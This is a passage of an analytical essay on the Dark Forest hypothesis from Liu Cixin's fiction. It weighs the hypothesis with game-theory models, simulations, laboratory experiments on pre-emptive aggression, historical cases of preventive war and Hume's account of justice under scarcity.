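Liu's argument starts from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds the chain of suspicion, in which civilisation A cannot tell whether civilisation B is peaceful, B cannot tell whether A is, A cannot tell what B believes about A, and so on. He also adds the technological explosion, in which a backward civilisation may overtake an advanced one in less time than they need to exchange messages, so A can't ignore B just because B is weak. Luo Ji concludes that A should destroy B as soon as A finds it. This would usually be a preventive attack, since B may not know that A exists.

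The fear of murderous aliens is older than Liu's novel. In 1983 the astronomer and writer David Brin described a "deadly probes" scenario, in which self-reproducing machines seek out and destroy other life. *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), applied game theory to it. Smith (2024) explains in a newsletter post, *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, that Brin's scenario needs only one murderous civilisation, from which the others hide, whereas Liu claims that any sensible civilisation would become murderous.

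### What the axioms leave out

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* is a blog post, not a peer-reviewed paper, but Ou checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so its conclusions likely follow from its assumptions. The check can't show that those assumptions are true of the real universe.

Ou finds that the two axioms do not imply Liu's conclusion. Civilisations could put survival first, compete for a fixed amount of matter and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced agreements, if strikes nearly always failed, or if they could respond to each other quickly. To rule out these escapes, Ou adds five conditions:

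- Nobody can enforce agreements.
- Nobody can verify another civilisation's intentions, because hostile and peaceful ones can send identical messages.
- Nothing travels faster than light.
- A civilisation's technology can leap ahead in less time than messages take to go back and forth.
- In at least some cases, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

The formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter. Competition for matter may make hostility more likely, but in the model fear alone can lead civilisations to attack.

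Slow communication makes cooperation harder but not impossible. In the earlier repeated game, a side should hold back if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If a round lasts 400 years, a civilisation must discount the future by no more than about 0.17 per cent a year to meet that condition. Human governments seldom look so far ahead, but a civilisation that had already lasted a million years might. This reasoning applies only if neither side can remove the other for good with a single blow.

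### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Let π be the chance that B will strike whatever A does. Ou includes two dangers in π. B may be hostile now, or it may be harmless now but become a deadly threat before A can check. If each has a 5 per cent chance, π is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that a civilisation that becomes able to destroy others will be willing to do so. That is a large assumption, because by the same standard A would count as a threat as soon as it had the weapons.

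A peaceful B might also strike out of fear. At each link in the chain, A has to allow for the peaceful civilisations that would strike if they were as afraid as A now is:

next level of fear = π + (1 − π) × share of peaceful civilisations that would strike at the present level

As in the earlier example of two equal sides, fear stays at π if all peaceful civilisations have the same threshold for striking (roughly 1 − q, where q is the chance that a strike succeeds) and π is below it, because the second part of the sum is then zero. In Liu's version, fear keeps growing. It would grow into certainty if the thresholds were spread evenly between no fear and complete certainty, but nothing in the axioms or the five conditions implies such a spread. Ou originally made the same mistake as Luo Ji, claiming that any doubt at all would grow into certainty, and corrected it in September 2026.

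The chain can also stop partway. Suppose a fifth of peaceful civilisations are nervous and strike once the risk of attack exceeds 5 per cent, while the others strike only if it exceeds 50 per cent.

| π | Level at which fear would settle | Who strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | Only those that would strike anyway |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | The nervous fifth as well |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | Everyone |

In the last row, π is below the threshold of most civilisations, but the nervous fifth raise the risk to 0.52, just enough to alarm the rest. So a nervous minority can make the chain of suspicion as destructive as Liu feared, and nobody knows how nervous alien civilisations would be.

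### Hiding and striking

If A and B have found each other, π and q determine which outcomes are stable. When π is 0.1 and striking costs almost nothing, there are three cases:

| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | Stable outcomes | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Peace and mutual attack | Wait |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Peace and mutual attack | Strike |
| Above 0.9 | Mutual attack only | Strike |

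The 0.45 comes from supposing that a peaceful B is equally likely to strike or wait. The total chance of an attack is then π + (1 − π)/2, or 0.55, and striking is better if this exceeds 1 − q. In general, striking is the risk-dominant choice when

q > (1 − π)/2

(The similar threshold of 0.47 in the earlier example was slightly higher because it also counted what the attacker loses by striking.) In Liu's scenario, civilisations are therefore right to strike on sight only if their strikes usually succeed.

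Hiding needs much less. Ou shows that a civilisation should hide rather than broadcast its position when

rise in the chance of being found × rise in danger once found × M > benefits of contact + cost of hiding

where M is again the loss from being destroyed. Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of being found by only 1 percentage point, that a tenth of civilisations are hostile, that their strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and that a civilisation nobody has found is safe. Broadcasting then adds 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.0007, to the risk of destruction. That sounds negligible, but it is enough to justify hiding if extinction is more than about 1,400 times as bad as missing the benefits of contact and paying to hide.

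A larger M strengthens the case for hiding but hardly affects the threshold for striking. Someone can therefore accept that extinction is almost infinitely bad and conclude that humans should keep quiet, yet still have no argument for striking another civilisation.

Even the case for silence can be disputed. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (2012), a peer-reviewed article, models aliens who may want either to talk or to exploit us. It recommends broadcasting occasionally, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate may be extremely low, but the paper still favours sending some messages because there are so many stars to try. An agent that wants only to survive would be harder to persuade, because it would value the benefits of contact only if they helped it live longer.

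### Simulated forests

Ou also ran two kinds of computer simulation, twelve times for each setting. In one, 100 civilisations each had a habit of broadcasting or hiding, and of striking or sparing any others they found. New civilisations copied the habits of survivors. A tenth were hostile, and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in every run, as the formula predicts.

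But striking almost died out too, falling to 2 per cent or less, even though its success rate of 0.7 was well above the threshold of 0.45. That threshold assumes that both sides have found each other. In the simulation, most victims had not found their attackers, so killing them prevented few attacks, while failed strikes and exposure put the attackers in danger. Striking survived only when hostile civilisations were common, strikes almost always succeeded and nobody else could see them.

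The other simulation is closer to Liu's novel. Civilisations grew, occasionally made a fivefold leap in capability, learned from the strikes they saw and used Ou's formulas to decide what to do. Non-hostile civilisations treated the others they found very differently depending on their size.

| Civilisation found | Share that non-hostile civilisations struck |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
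| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About the same size | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Civilisations of equal strength left each other alone because a failed strike would bring a dangerous reply, but weak ones could hardly reply. The typical non-hostile civilisation struck 36 per cent of those it found, and 37 per cent when Ou removed the hostile types. Every attacker in that version was trying to survive, and the danger it faced came from others doing the same.

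The result depends on attackers losing very little by striking. In these runs, an attacker lost one two-thousandth as much by striking as it would by being destroyed. When Ou raised that loss to a twentieth, the typical civilisation struck only 1 per cent of those it found. A civilisation that gave its victim's extinction a twentieth of the weight it gave its own would see a strike that was sure to succeed as a loss of about the same size. Ou didn't test this, but it suggests that a little concern for others might have kept the forest nearly peaceful, much as it stopped the slightly caring agent from striking in the earlier example.

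Growth matters as much as cost. When all civilisations had fixed and equal capabilities, none struck first, and 87 per cent of newcomers survived their first 100 steps, compared with 13 per cent when capabilities grew. Without the sudden leaps, the share of civilisations struck fell from 36 to 18 per cent. Ou chose all these settings and left out alliances, so the percentages illustrate the argument but don't predict how real aliens would behave.

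### Would a shared language help?

Liu more or less assumes that civilisations can't reassure each other. In *A Game of Stars*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Futures*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) give a philosophical reason to think he is right. They start from an influential view that the meaning of an utterance comes from its use in a context. A linguist living among strangers can learn their language by watching what they do as they speak and testing guesses. Two civilisations exchanging radio signals share no surroundings in which to do this, and a wrong guess might take centuries to correct. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that signals alone can't produce meaningful communication.

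They think this may lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will. They therefore call interstellar contact an underestimated existential risk. They would also treat the location of an alien civilisation as an information hazard, knowledge that is dangerous to spread.

A and B may share some context, since both can do mathematics and observe the same stars, but that is not enough to make a promise of peace believable. A common language would not be enough either, because a hostile civilisation would also say that it came in peace. Without one, however, A and B lose the chance to calm their mutual fear by talking, which can sometimes work even when messages are neither binding nor verifiable, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race.

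Two civilisations that cannot talk may still have no reason to attack if neither can reliably destroy the other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect fear to push both sides towards the risk-dominant choice, and in Ou's model that choice is to wait if strikes usually fail.

Jebari and Asker later argued in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (*The Monist*, 2024) that contact might be less dangerous. If we found a civilisation nearby, we could infer that there are probably many others we haven't seen, because we would be unlikely to have one so close if civilisations were very rare. If there are many and none has attacked us, something may be preventing attacks. Both sides can reason this way, and if both conclude that the other is unlikely to attack, neither has to strike out of fear.

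This is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, though it isn't clear by how much. A civilisation that others had destroyed would not be around to notice its neighbours, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. We may also have survived only because the others haven't found us yet. And as Ou points out, each extra civilisation is another possible attacker, which strengthens the case for hiding. A crowded universe might therefore give A less reason to shoot but more reason to stay quiet.

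### Survivors and witnesses

In *MAD with aliens?*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Acta Astronautica*, Korhonen (2013) examines what an attacker would have to get right. He accepts that aliens could decide to destroy humanity without malice, because a spacecraft fast enough to travel between stars is also a weapon. At half the speed of light, a one-tonne craft has kinetic energy equal to about 3.3 gigatons of TNT, roughly half that of all the world's nuclear weapons. A civilisation on a single planet could reasonably fear anyone able to build such a craft.

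But the attacker would be acting on old information. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, the average distance between them would be about 200 light years. An attack would therefore arrive at least 400 years after the victim sent the signals that provoked it, and by then the victim might have colonies or weapons of its own. It might also have been stronger than it looked all along. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes from their sails that his galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might also create a weak-looking decoy to find out who attacks it.

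Survivors are dangerous too, because an attack proves to them that somebody wants them dead. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would number 7 billion again in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says a little over 700, but that would take growth of about 2 per cent.) An attack that left survivors would therefore give the attacker very little lasting safety.

Other civilisations may also see the attack and decide that the attacker is too dangerous to live near. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim or of the attacker.

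To escape punishment, the attacker has to find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate and have no witness able and willing to intervene. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

chance of a counterattack = 1 − (found × hit × destroyed × no witness)

If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.185. If it is 90 per cent sure, the chance is 0.34. For comparison, he cites work on nuclear strategy suggesting that the ability to destroy ten cities, home to perhaps 8 per cent of the American population, is enough to deter the United States.

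These figures should make an attacker hesitate, but they don't show that attacking is irrational. An agent that wants only to survive has to compare the risk of a counterattack with the risk of waiting. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other side will destroy it, an 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack is the smaller danger. Korhonen's argument is strongest against the kind of attack he mainly discusses, an attack on a civilisation that has done no harm but might become dangerous one day.

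Korhonen also argues that a civilisation gains no safety by attacking a victim that poses no threat, and that attacking one that does pose a threat risks retaliation. Ou's second simulation suggests a gap in this argument, since a weak civilisation that is harmless today may be dangerous in a thousand years. Korhonen would presumably reply that interstellar attacks are too slow to arrive while the victim is still weak. That is plausible if the victim is growing quickly, but less so if it is growing slowly and the attacker is close.

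Witnesses can also each wait for another to strike. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Games*, turns several situations from Liu's novels into formal games. According to Dam's preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), it treats the decision to strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a job done but would rather somebody else did it. Every hunter that sees a dangerous newcomer benefits if another takes the risk of shooting.

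Suppose a hunter loses a tenth as much by striking as it gains from the newcomer's death. Suppose also that all the hunters strike with the same probability, set so that none would gain by changing its own. With two hunters, each strikes 90 per cent of the time, so the newcomer survives 1 per cent of the time. With ten, each strikes only about 23 per cent of the time, and the newcomer survives about 8 per cent of the time. The newcomer is therefore slightly safer with ten hunters than with two, but much less safe than with none.

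In some of Navarro and Pereau's games, an outsider immediately destroys any civilisation whose position becomes known. This gives a weak side a way to deter a strong one. In Liu's novel, Luo Ji stops an alien invasion of Earth by threatening to broadcast the invaders' position to the universe. His threat works only because some other civilisation would destroy any civilisation it locates.

### When nobody knows who is watching

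Korhonen's attacker can at least quantify the risk of witnesses. Dam asks how much A can conclude if it has found B but can never be sure that it knows about everyone else. He examined 16 treatments of the decision to strike, and ten of them assume that each player knows who all the others are.

In Dam's model, A wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. It can strike B, collaborate with B or do neither. Parties that A has not seen may attack A, help A or destroy B, and their actions may depend on A's.

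Suppose A knows that B is an aggressor that will attack it in every step after the first. A has a 0.9 chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks, B's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and A's strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time. Counting the first step and two later ones, the number of steps that A can expect to live to see is

striking: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 2.63

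doing neither: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 1.91

For the last term in each sum, A must survive the ordinary dangers of two steps, and B must either be gone or fail in its attack. If nobody else acts, striking is better for A by about 0.72 steps.

Now suppose that an unseen party, C, destroys B straight away whatever A does. C then protects A if A held back and attacks it if it struck. With C nearly certain to succeed, A can expect about 1.9 steps if it strikes and 2.8 if it doesn't, so striking is worse by 0.9. If w is the chance that C acts, striking is still better when

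0.722 × (1 − w) > 0.9 × w

which means when w is below about 0.445. Dam proves that no unseen party could damage the case for striking more than C does. As long as A puts the chance of any unseen party acting at or below 0.445, it should therefore strike, whatever it thinks such a party would do. Above 0.445, the answer depends on what A expects from them, and an A that thought they would punish hesitation should still strike.

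The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over 200. Destroying B protects A only from B, while a powerful friend might protect A from nearly everything, which is worth more the longer it lasts. Dam shows that the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including restraint and collaboration, if an unseen party might be close enough to respond by the next step.

If A could rule out help from unseen parties, the threshold for striking the known aggressor would rise only to 0.471 over two later steps. The thresholds for striking and for neither striking nor collaborating would both stay below one half. Only the case for collaboration would become much more robust, with its threshold over 60 later steps rising from 0.459 to 0.85 if the partner returns A's cooperation.

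Dam insists that his results "recommend no course", not even restraint, because an unseen party might just as well punish A for holding back. He constructs a case in which A becomes safer by striking a harmless B. The strike reveals A to a weak attacker, and a strong attacker then goes elsewhere because it is less likely to find A still alive. A can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it neither strikes nor reveals itself.

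Dam's thresholds protect A against the worst possible belief about strangers. Few real decision-makers know so little that they must consider every belief, since a government usually has some idea which other powers exist and how they would react to an attack. But Liu's civilisations know almost nothing about their neighbours, so Luo Ji can't justify shooting on sight by pointing only to the danger from his target.

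### Is the forest dark?

Smith agrees that hiding from a possible killer makes sense, but he thinks Liu is wrong to assume that civilisations can hide easily. Space is mostly transparent, and humans can already detect planets around other stars. A civilisation able to destroy such planets could presumably build much better telescopes. If it wanted its rivals dead, it could inspect every star and attack whatever it found, without waiting for anyone to broadcast. Smith thinks the survival of clumsy, low-tech humans in Liu's story suggests that nobody there is doing this.

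The best reply is that a civilisation that can't hide completely still has reason not to broadcast if doing so would make it somewhat easier to find. Signs of human technology also haven't travelled very far yet, since radio signals from a century ago have reached only the stars within 100 light years. But this doesn't explain why nobody attacked earlier. Earth showed signs of life long before it had radio, and Korhonen notes that a hostile civilisation would be foolish to wait until its victims had developed technology.

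Smith also asks who does the killing if everyone is hiding. A frightened civilisation would avoid building large structures or powerful spacecraft that others might see, and it is hard to exterminate anyone without them. In Ou's second simulation, about 90 per cent of established civilisations hid, yet they went on killing their weaker neighbours. So civilisations can hide and still kill, provided their weapons are hard to see. When a strike had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, the share of discoveries that ended in a strike fell from 36 to 14 per cent. A weapon that can destroy a civilisation light years away would probably need an enormous amount of energy and may be impossible to use discreetly.

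## How often do people and states strike first out of fear?

In laboratory games, between a fifth and just over half of people will pay to strike first at a stranger who could strike them. States seem far more restrained, since only a handful of wars since 1816 have begun because one side thought the other was about to attack. Part of this difference may be real, but the games also make a first strike safer than almost any attack outside the laboratory, and most cases where a frightened government holds back leave little evidence.

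### Fear without greed

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game to test whether people attack from fear alone. Two strangers at separate computers each receive 1,500 yen, and either may press a red button within 60 seconds. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first loses 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 and can no longer press.

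Nobody can make money by pressing the button, so greed is not a motive. People might still pay 100 yen to press it, either out of spite, to make a stranger lose 1,000 yen, or out of fear, to avoid losing 1,000 yen themselves. To separate these motives, the experiment paired some participants with a rival who had no button. Half of the 32 people whose rival could strike pressed the button, compared with one of the 26 whose rival could not.

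Pressing was also the better choice for anyone who cared only about money. Let r be the chance that the other person presses, and suppose that each is equally likely to be faster if both do. The average losses are then:

waiting = 1,000r; pressing = 100 + 450r

Pressing is better when the chance that the other participant will press is above about 18%. Half the participants pressed, so a participant could expect to lose 500 yen by waiting but only 325 by pressing. Those who pressed out of fear were right to be afraid, but only because others were afraid too, which is how a Hobbesian trap works.

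The attack rate fell when there was less to fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, who each received 1,000 yen and stood to lose only 500 if attacked. With these stakes, pressing is better only if r is above a third. Pressing is the risk-dominant choice in both versions, but only 19 per cent pressed in this one, so those who did lost more on average than if they had waited.

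Of the 34 who pressed in that experiment, 17 said they would have been happier if both sides had held back, 12 said they would have been equally happy either way, and only five preferred a successful attack. People who have just attacked have a reason to describe their motives flatteringly, so the first experiment, in which the rival was harmless, is better evidence of motive.

That comparison has not produced equally clear results everywhere. When Liu, Song and Li (2022) ran it with 140 Chinese students in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, nearly a third attacked a rival who could not harm them.

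| Experiment | Attacker's loss / victim's loss | Attacked a rival who could strike | Attacked a rival who could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 100 / 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 50% | 4% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second experiment | 100 / 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 30% | Not tested |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 100 / 500 of 1,000 yen | 19% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 / 100 of 150 coins | 57% | 32% |

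Fear explains less than half of the attacks, according to the Chinese figures. But the instructions described pressing as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which may have led some people to press when there was no danger.

### When disarming costs no more

Liu and colleagues also ran something close to the earlier test for malice, which offers an attacker a harmless option at no extra cost. In a second game, they added a blue button that took 10 coins from each player and prevented any further attack. It cost the person pressing it the same as the red button and protected them equally well, but the other player lost 10 coins instead of 100.

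When the rival could strike, the share who pressed red fell from 57 to 13 per cent, and 46 per cent pressed blue. So most of the attackers seem to have wanted safety and had no wish to do harm. The 13 per cent who still pressed red may have been malevolent, though an indifferent person would also have had no reason to prefer blue. Some people may have been confused, because 11 per cent paid to disarm a rival who could not attack.

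*War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among students in the United States, China and Japan. An attack in the study's game cost the victim the whole reward, which was 14 dollars for the Americans. When the experimenters then offered attackers a gentler option, a blue button, more than half in each country switched to it. The offer may have hinted that they ought to switch, so these figures could understate how many would have chosen harm unprompted.

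### Spite without fear

Other experiments test for spite directly. In the joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) introduced in *The pleasure of being nasty*, two players each receive some money and decide how much of the other's to destroy, though they gain nothing by destroying it. When the computer also destroyed money at random, so that victims could not tell whether a person was to blame, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions.

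Spite therefore isn't as rare as the harmless-rival comparison suggests, at least when nobody can trace it. In the button game, the attacker had to pay and the victim would know that the loss was deliberate. The supplement to *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (2025) pools 326 results from games of destruction, in which players destroyed an average of 20 per cent of what they could have. The average was 9 per cent in the Americas and 35 per cent in Africa. Some of these games let players avenge earlier harm, so the figures don't measure spite alone.

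Destruction became rare when victims could see who had destroyed their money. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes Abbink and Sadrieh's explanation that players feared retaliation. A victim in this game could hit back in a later round, so fear restrained players. In the button game, fear provoked them to strike because a player hit by the red button could not respond. Submarine missiles keep the peace by allowing a country to retaliate after it has been attacked.

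In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied fear and spite with a single game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can deactivate the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't retaliate. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, so players were protecting themselves against malice that hardly any of them had. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

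### Groups and nations

Wars are fought between groups, and people may be more willing to attack for their group than for themselves. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, varied whether participants saw their group as the offensive or defensive side in a conflict. The wish to protect the group led people to retaliate and also to attack groups that might become a threat, while removing the threat brought complete peace.

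In a larger experiment, some participants did choose to harm the other group. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, gave 973 American Democrats 100 units of money each and put them in groups of three, facing groups of Republicans. Participants could keep their units, spend them to benefit their own group, or spend them to benefit their own group by the same amount while also harming the Republicans. On average, they spent 22.5 units on the harmful option when the Republicans could harm them and 16.6 when the Republicans could not.

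So about three-quarters of the harm remained without the threat. Columbus and colleagues point out that Böhm's team had removed the other group's decision, while in their own study the Republicans still made a choice that might be hostile but had no effect, so participants may have resented the intention. Harming the Republicans also did not protect the Democrats in this game, so the behaviour looks more like revenge in advance than pre-emption. The best predictor of it was the belief that other Democrats would do the same.

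Merely belonging to different groups does not seem to make people more afraid. When experimenters sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, the students attacked members of both groups at the same rate. Nationality did matter in Jing and colleagues' experiment, where Chinese students attacked Japanese students 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Japanese students attacked Chinese students 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. The Americans, however, treated all three nationalities alike. In a second experiment, American adults attacked Chinese participants less often after watching a television interview that described trade between the two countries as good for both.

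Being stronger than an opponent may make people feel safer, but it may also make them more willing to attack. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found the highest attack rate among groups of three facing one person. They had expected people to attack most often when they faced a group, because groups are frightening. The result resembles the simulations in which civilisations attacked weaker rivals but not equal ones.

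*The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (Kunst and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey across 58 countries in which intentions to use extremist violence in defence of one's group were far more common than offensive ones. But the defensive intentions were linked mainly to narcissism and Machiavellianism. A defensive motive therefore doesn't show that someone is otherwise harmless, and almost anyone who plans an attack can describe it as defence.

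### Wars that began in fear of an attack

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted how often states had really gone to war to pre-empt an attack. He included a war only if it began mainly because the attacker believed that it would itself come under attack soon. Of more than sixty wars between states since 1816, he found three:

- The First World War, in which Germany attacked after Russia had begun to mobilise.
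- China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, as American-led forces approached its border.
- Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai.

Even these three wars had other causes. Germany also feared that Russia would be stronger in a few years, China wanted to save the North Korean government, and Israel wanted to reopen a blocked shipping route. A stricter count might include fewer than three wars, and a looser one would add those in which fear of an attack played a smaller part.

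Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that fires first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies, as Israel's leaders feared in 1973. Leaders are also seldom certain that an attack is coming, and if they wait, there may be no war. The players in the button game had no allies to lose, and an attack cost them less than a quarter of their money.

### Fear of decline

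States have acted more often on the fear of a distant danger. The historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Jack Levy is more careful in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). He treats prevention as a motive that can be stronger or weaker, because a state that fears decline may also want territory or prestige. This makes preventive wars hard to count. Almost any attacker can point to some way its rival was growing stronger, and those that wanted territory have good reason to use this as an excuse.

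Levy and Joseph Gochal later examined Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a test of the claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars. Egypt had agreed the previous year to buy a large quantity of Soviet-designed weapons from Czechoslovakia. Israel's leaders expected Israel to be much weaker once the Egyptian army had learned to use them, and attacked first. They also had other aims and a promise of British and French help, so the case doesn't show that fear of decline alone would have been enough to make them attack.

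That fear is easier to isolate in a laboratory. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game much like the example of the rising rival. They fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself to later terms, as the theory of the commitment problem predicts. Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars. Communication should have little effect if promises are worthless, so the players seem to have trusted each other more than the theory predicts.

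### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

The United States had an unusually strong motive for preventive war after the Second World War. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat.

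The historian Marc Trachtenberg traced this line of thought in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), whose title refers to the shrinking value of the American lead. He found that officials and officers took preventive war more seriously than most historians had assumed. Preventive war also had supporters outside the government, although the best-known quotations need to be read with some care.

John von Neumann's remark about bombing at one o'clock instead of five comes from Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* magazine in February 1957. Blair was reporting how von Neumann used to talk, and von Neumann could no longer confirm or deny the quote. There is little doubt that he favoured preventive war, but his exact words are less certain.

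The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is harder to classify. In the late 1940s he mainly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, hoping it would give way. In November 1948 newspapers reported one of his speeches as a call to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Russell protested that he had only set out the alternatives, but in a private letter in May 1948 he had accepted that a war might be worth fighting even if it devastated Western Europe. He later denied having supported preventive war, then told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that it was entirely true that he had. Although he was willing to carry out his threat, it was still quite different from von Neumann's advice because it left the Soviet government a way to avoid war.

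While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it had too few to be sure of winning a war against the Soviet Union. It had 13 in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, years before most American analysts expected it to.

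The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 revived the idea of preventive war, which Navy Secretary Matthews and General Anderson publicly supported. President Truman replied in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His government chose to rearm instead, roughly tripling military spending in three years. Commitment-problem models of a declining power tend to leave out this option because in them the declining side cannot change the shift in power.

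By 1954 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. Eisenhower, who had raised a similar possibility with Dulles the year before, turned against the idea. He asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed such a war, and by January 1955 his official security policy ruled it out.

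There were both practical and moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union throughout. The Americans had too few bombs to win easily in 1947, and by 1954 the Soviet Union could at least have devastated America's allies in return. So we cannot tell from this case whether moral objections alone would have held back a government that expected an easy success. Groves's memorandum suggests that at least some people would have been willing to attack in those circumstances.

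### From small stakes to extinction

The players in these experiments risked little. *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* used higher stakes than most, but it gave each player only 3,000 yen to play with, which is less than 30 dollars. People attacked more often in the experiments where they could lose more, but those experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody seems to have varied the loss within a single experiment. The pattern is therefore at most weak evidence that people would attack very readily to avoid extinction.

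There is also a mathematical reason not to extend the trend. If a player loses c by attacking and L by being attacked, and both are equally fast, pressing the red button is better when

r > 2c / (L + c)

As L grows, this threshold falls towards zero, so even a tiny fear would justify an attack. In the earlier model of two armed rivals, making destruction worse hardly lowered the threshold, because a strike could fail and provoke a deadly reply. The red button never fails, so the experiments show how people behave when a first strike is certain to disarm the rival. That is rarely true of a war, and it was not true of any attack Eisenhower could have ordered.

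The historical record has a different weakness. Experimenters know how many people faced a dangerous rival, so they can calculate what share attacked. Reiter's count gives the share of wars that began in fear of an imminent attack, not the share of frightened governments that struck. If governments expected an attack on ten occasions since 1816, three pre-emptive wars would be a rate of 30 per cent, higher than in one of the laboratory experiments. If they expected one on 300 occasions, the rate would be 1 per cent.

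Nobody knows how often governments have considered a first strike and decided against it, because they have good reason to keep such decisions secret. Historians know about the American debate because officials wrote much of it down and later governments released the records. Other cases are probably documented in archives that remain closed, and some were probably never recorded.

Most of the governments in these wars also expected their people to survive a defeat. The closest comparison to an agent facing extinction is a nuclear power that expects a disarming attack, and no nuclear power has yet struck another for that reason. That record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If there had been ten serious crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of a first strike, the world would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten without one.

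## Can scarcity or uncertainty drive an otherwise ethical society to it?

A decent society might attack its neighbour if it believed that only one of them could survive and if its objection to killing had limits. It might come to believe this because there is too little for both, or because it can't tell whether the neighbour will one day destroy it. The restraint of the American officials who rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union is a poor guide to what such a society would do, because they didn't think the two countries were competing for the last of the world's food. Still, most shortages can be dealt with in better ways than war, and people seem to fight more readily over shortages they fear than over those they already live with.

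### Justice in a famine

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that the rules of justice bind people only because they are useful. By justice he mainly means respect for property and promises. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would need such rules. But a society may be so short of necessities that no amount of thrift or work can save most of its members. The rules then protect nobody, and self-preservation takes their place. After a shipwreck, a man may grab whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it.

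Hume's examples of want involve taking things, not killing people. Magistrates open private granaries, and a starving crowd divides the bread equally, using violence if necessary. He says people in such want may use any means "which prudence can dictate, or humanity permit", and he treats humanity as separate from justice. If rational creatures were too weak ever to resist us, he thinks, we would owe them no justice, but humanity would still require us to treat them gently. So a starving society might have no duty to respect its neighbours' property and still do wrong by exterminating those neighbours.

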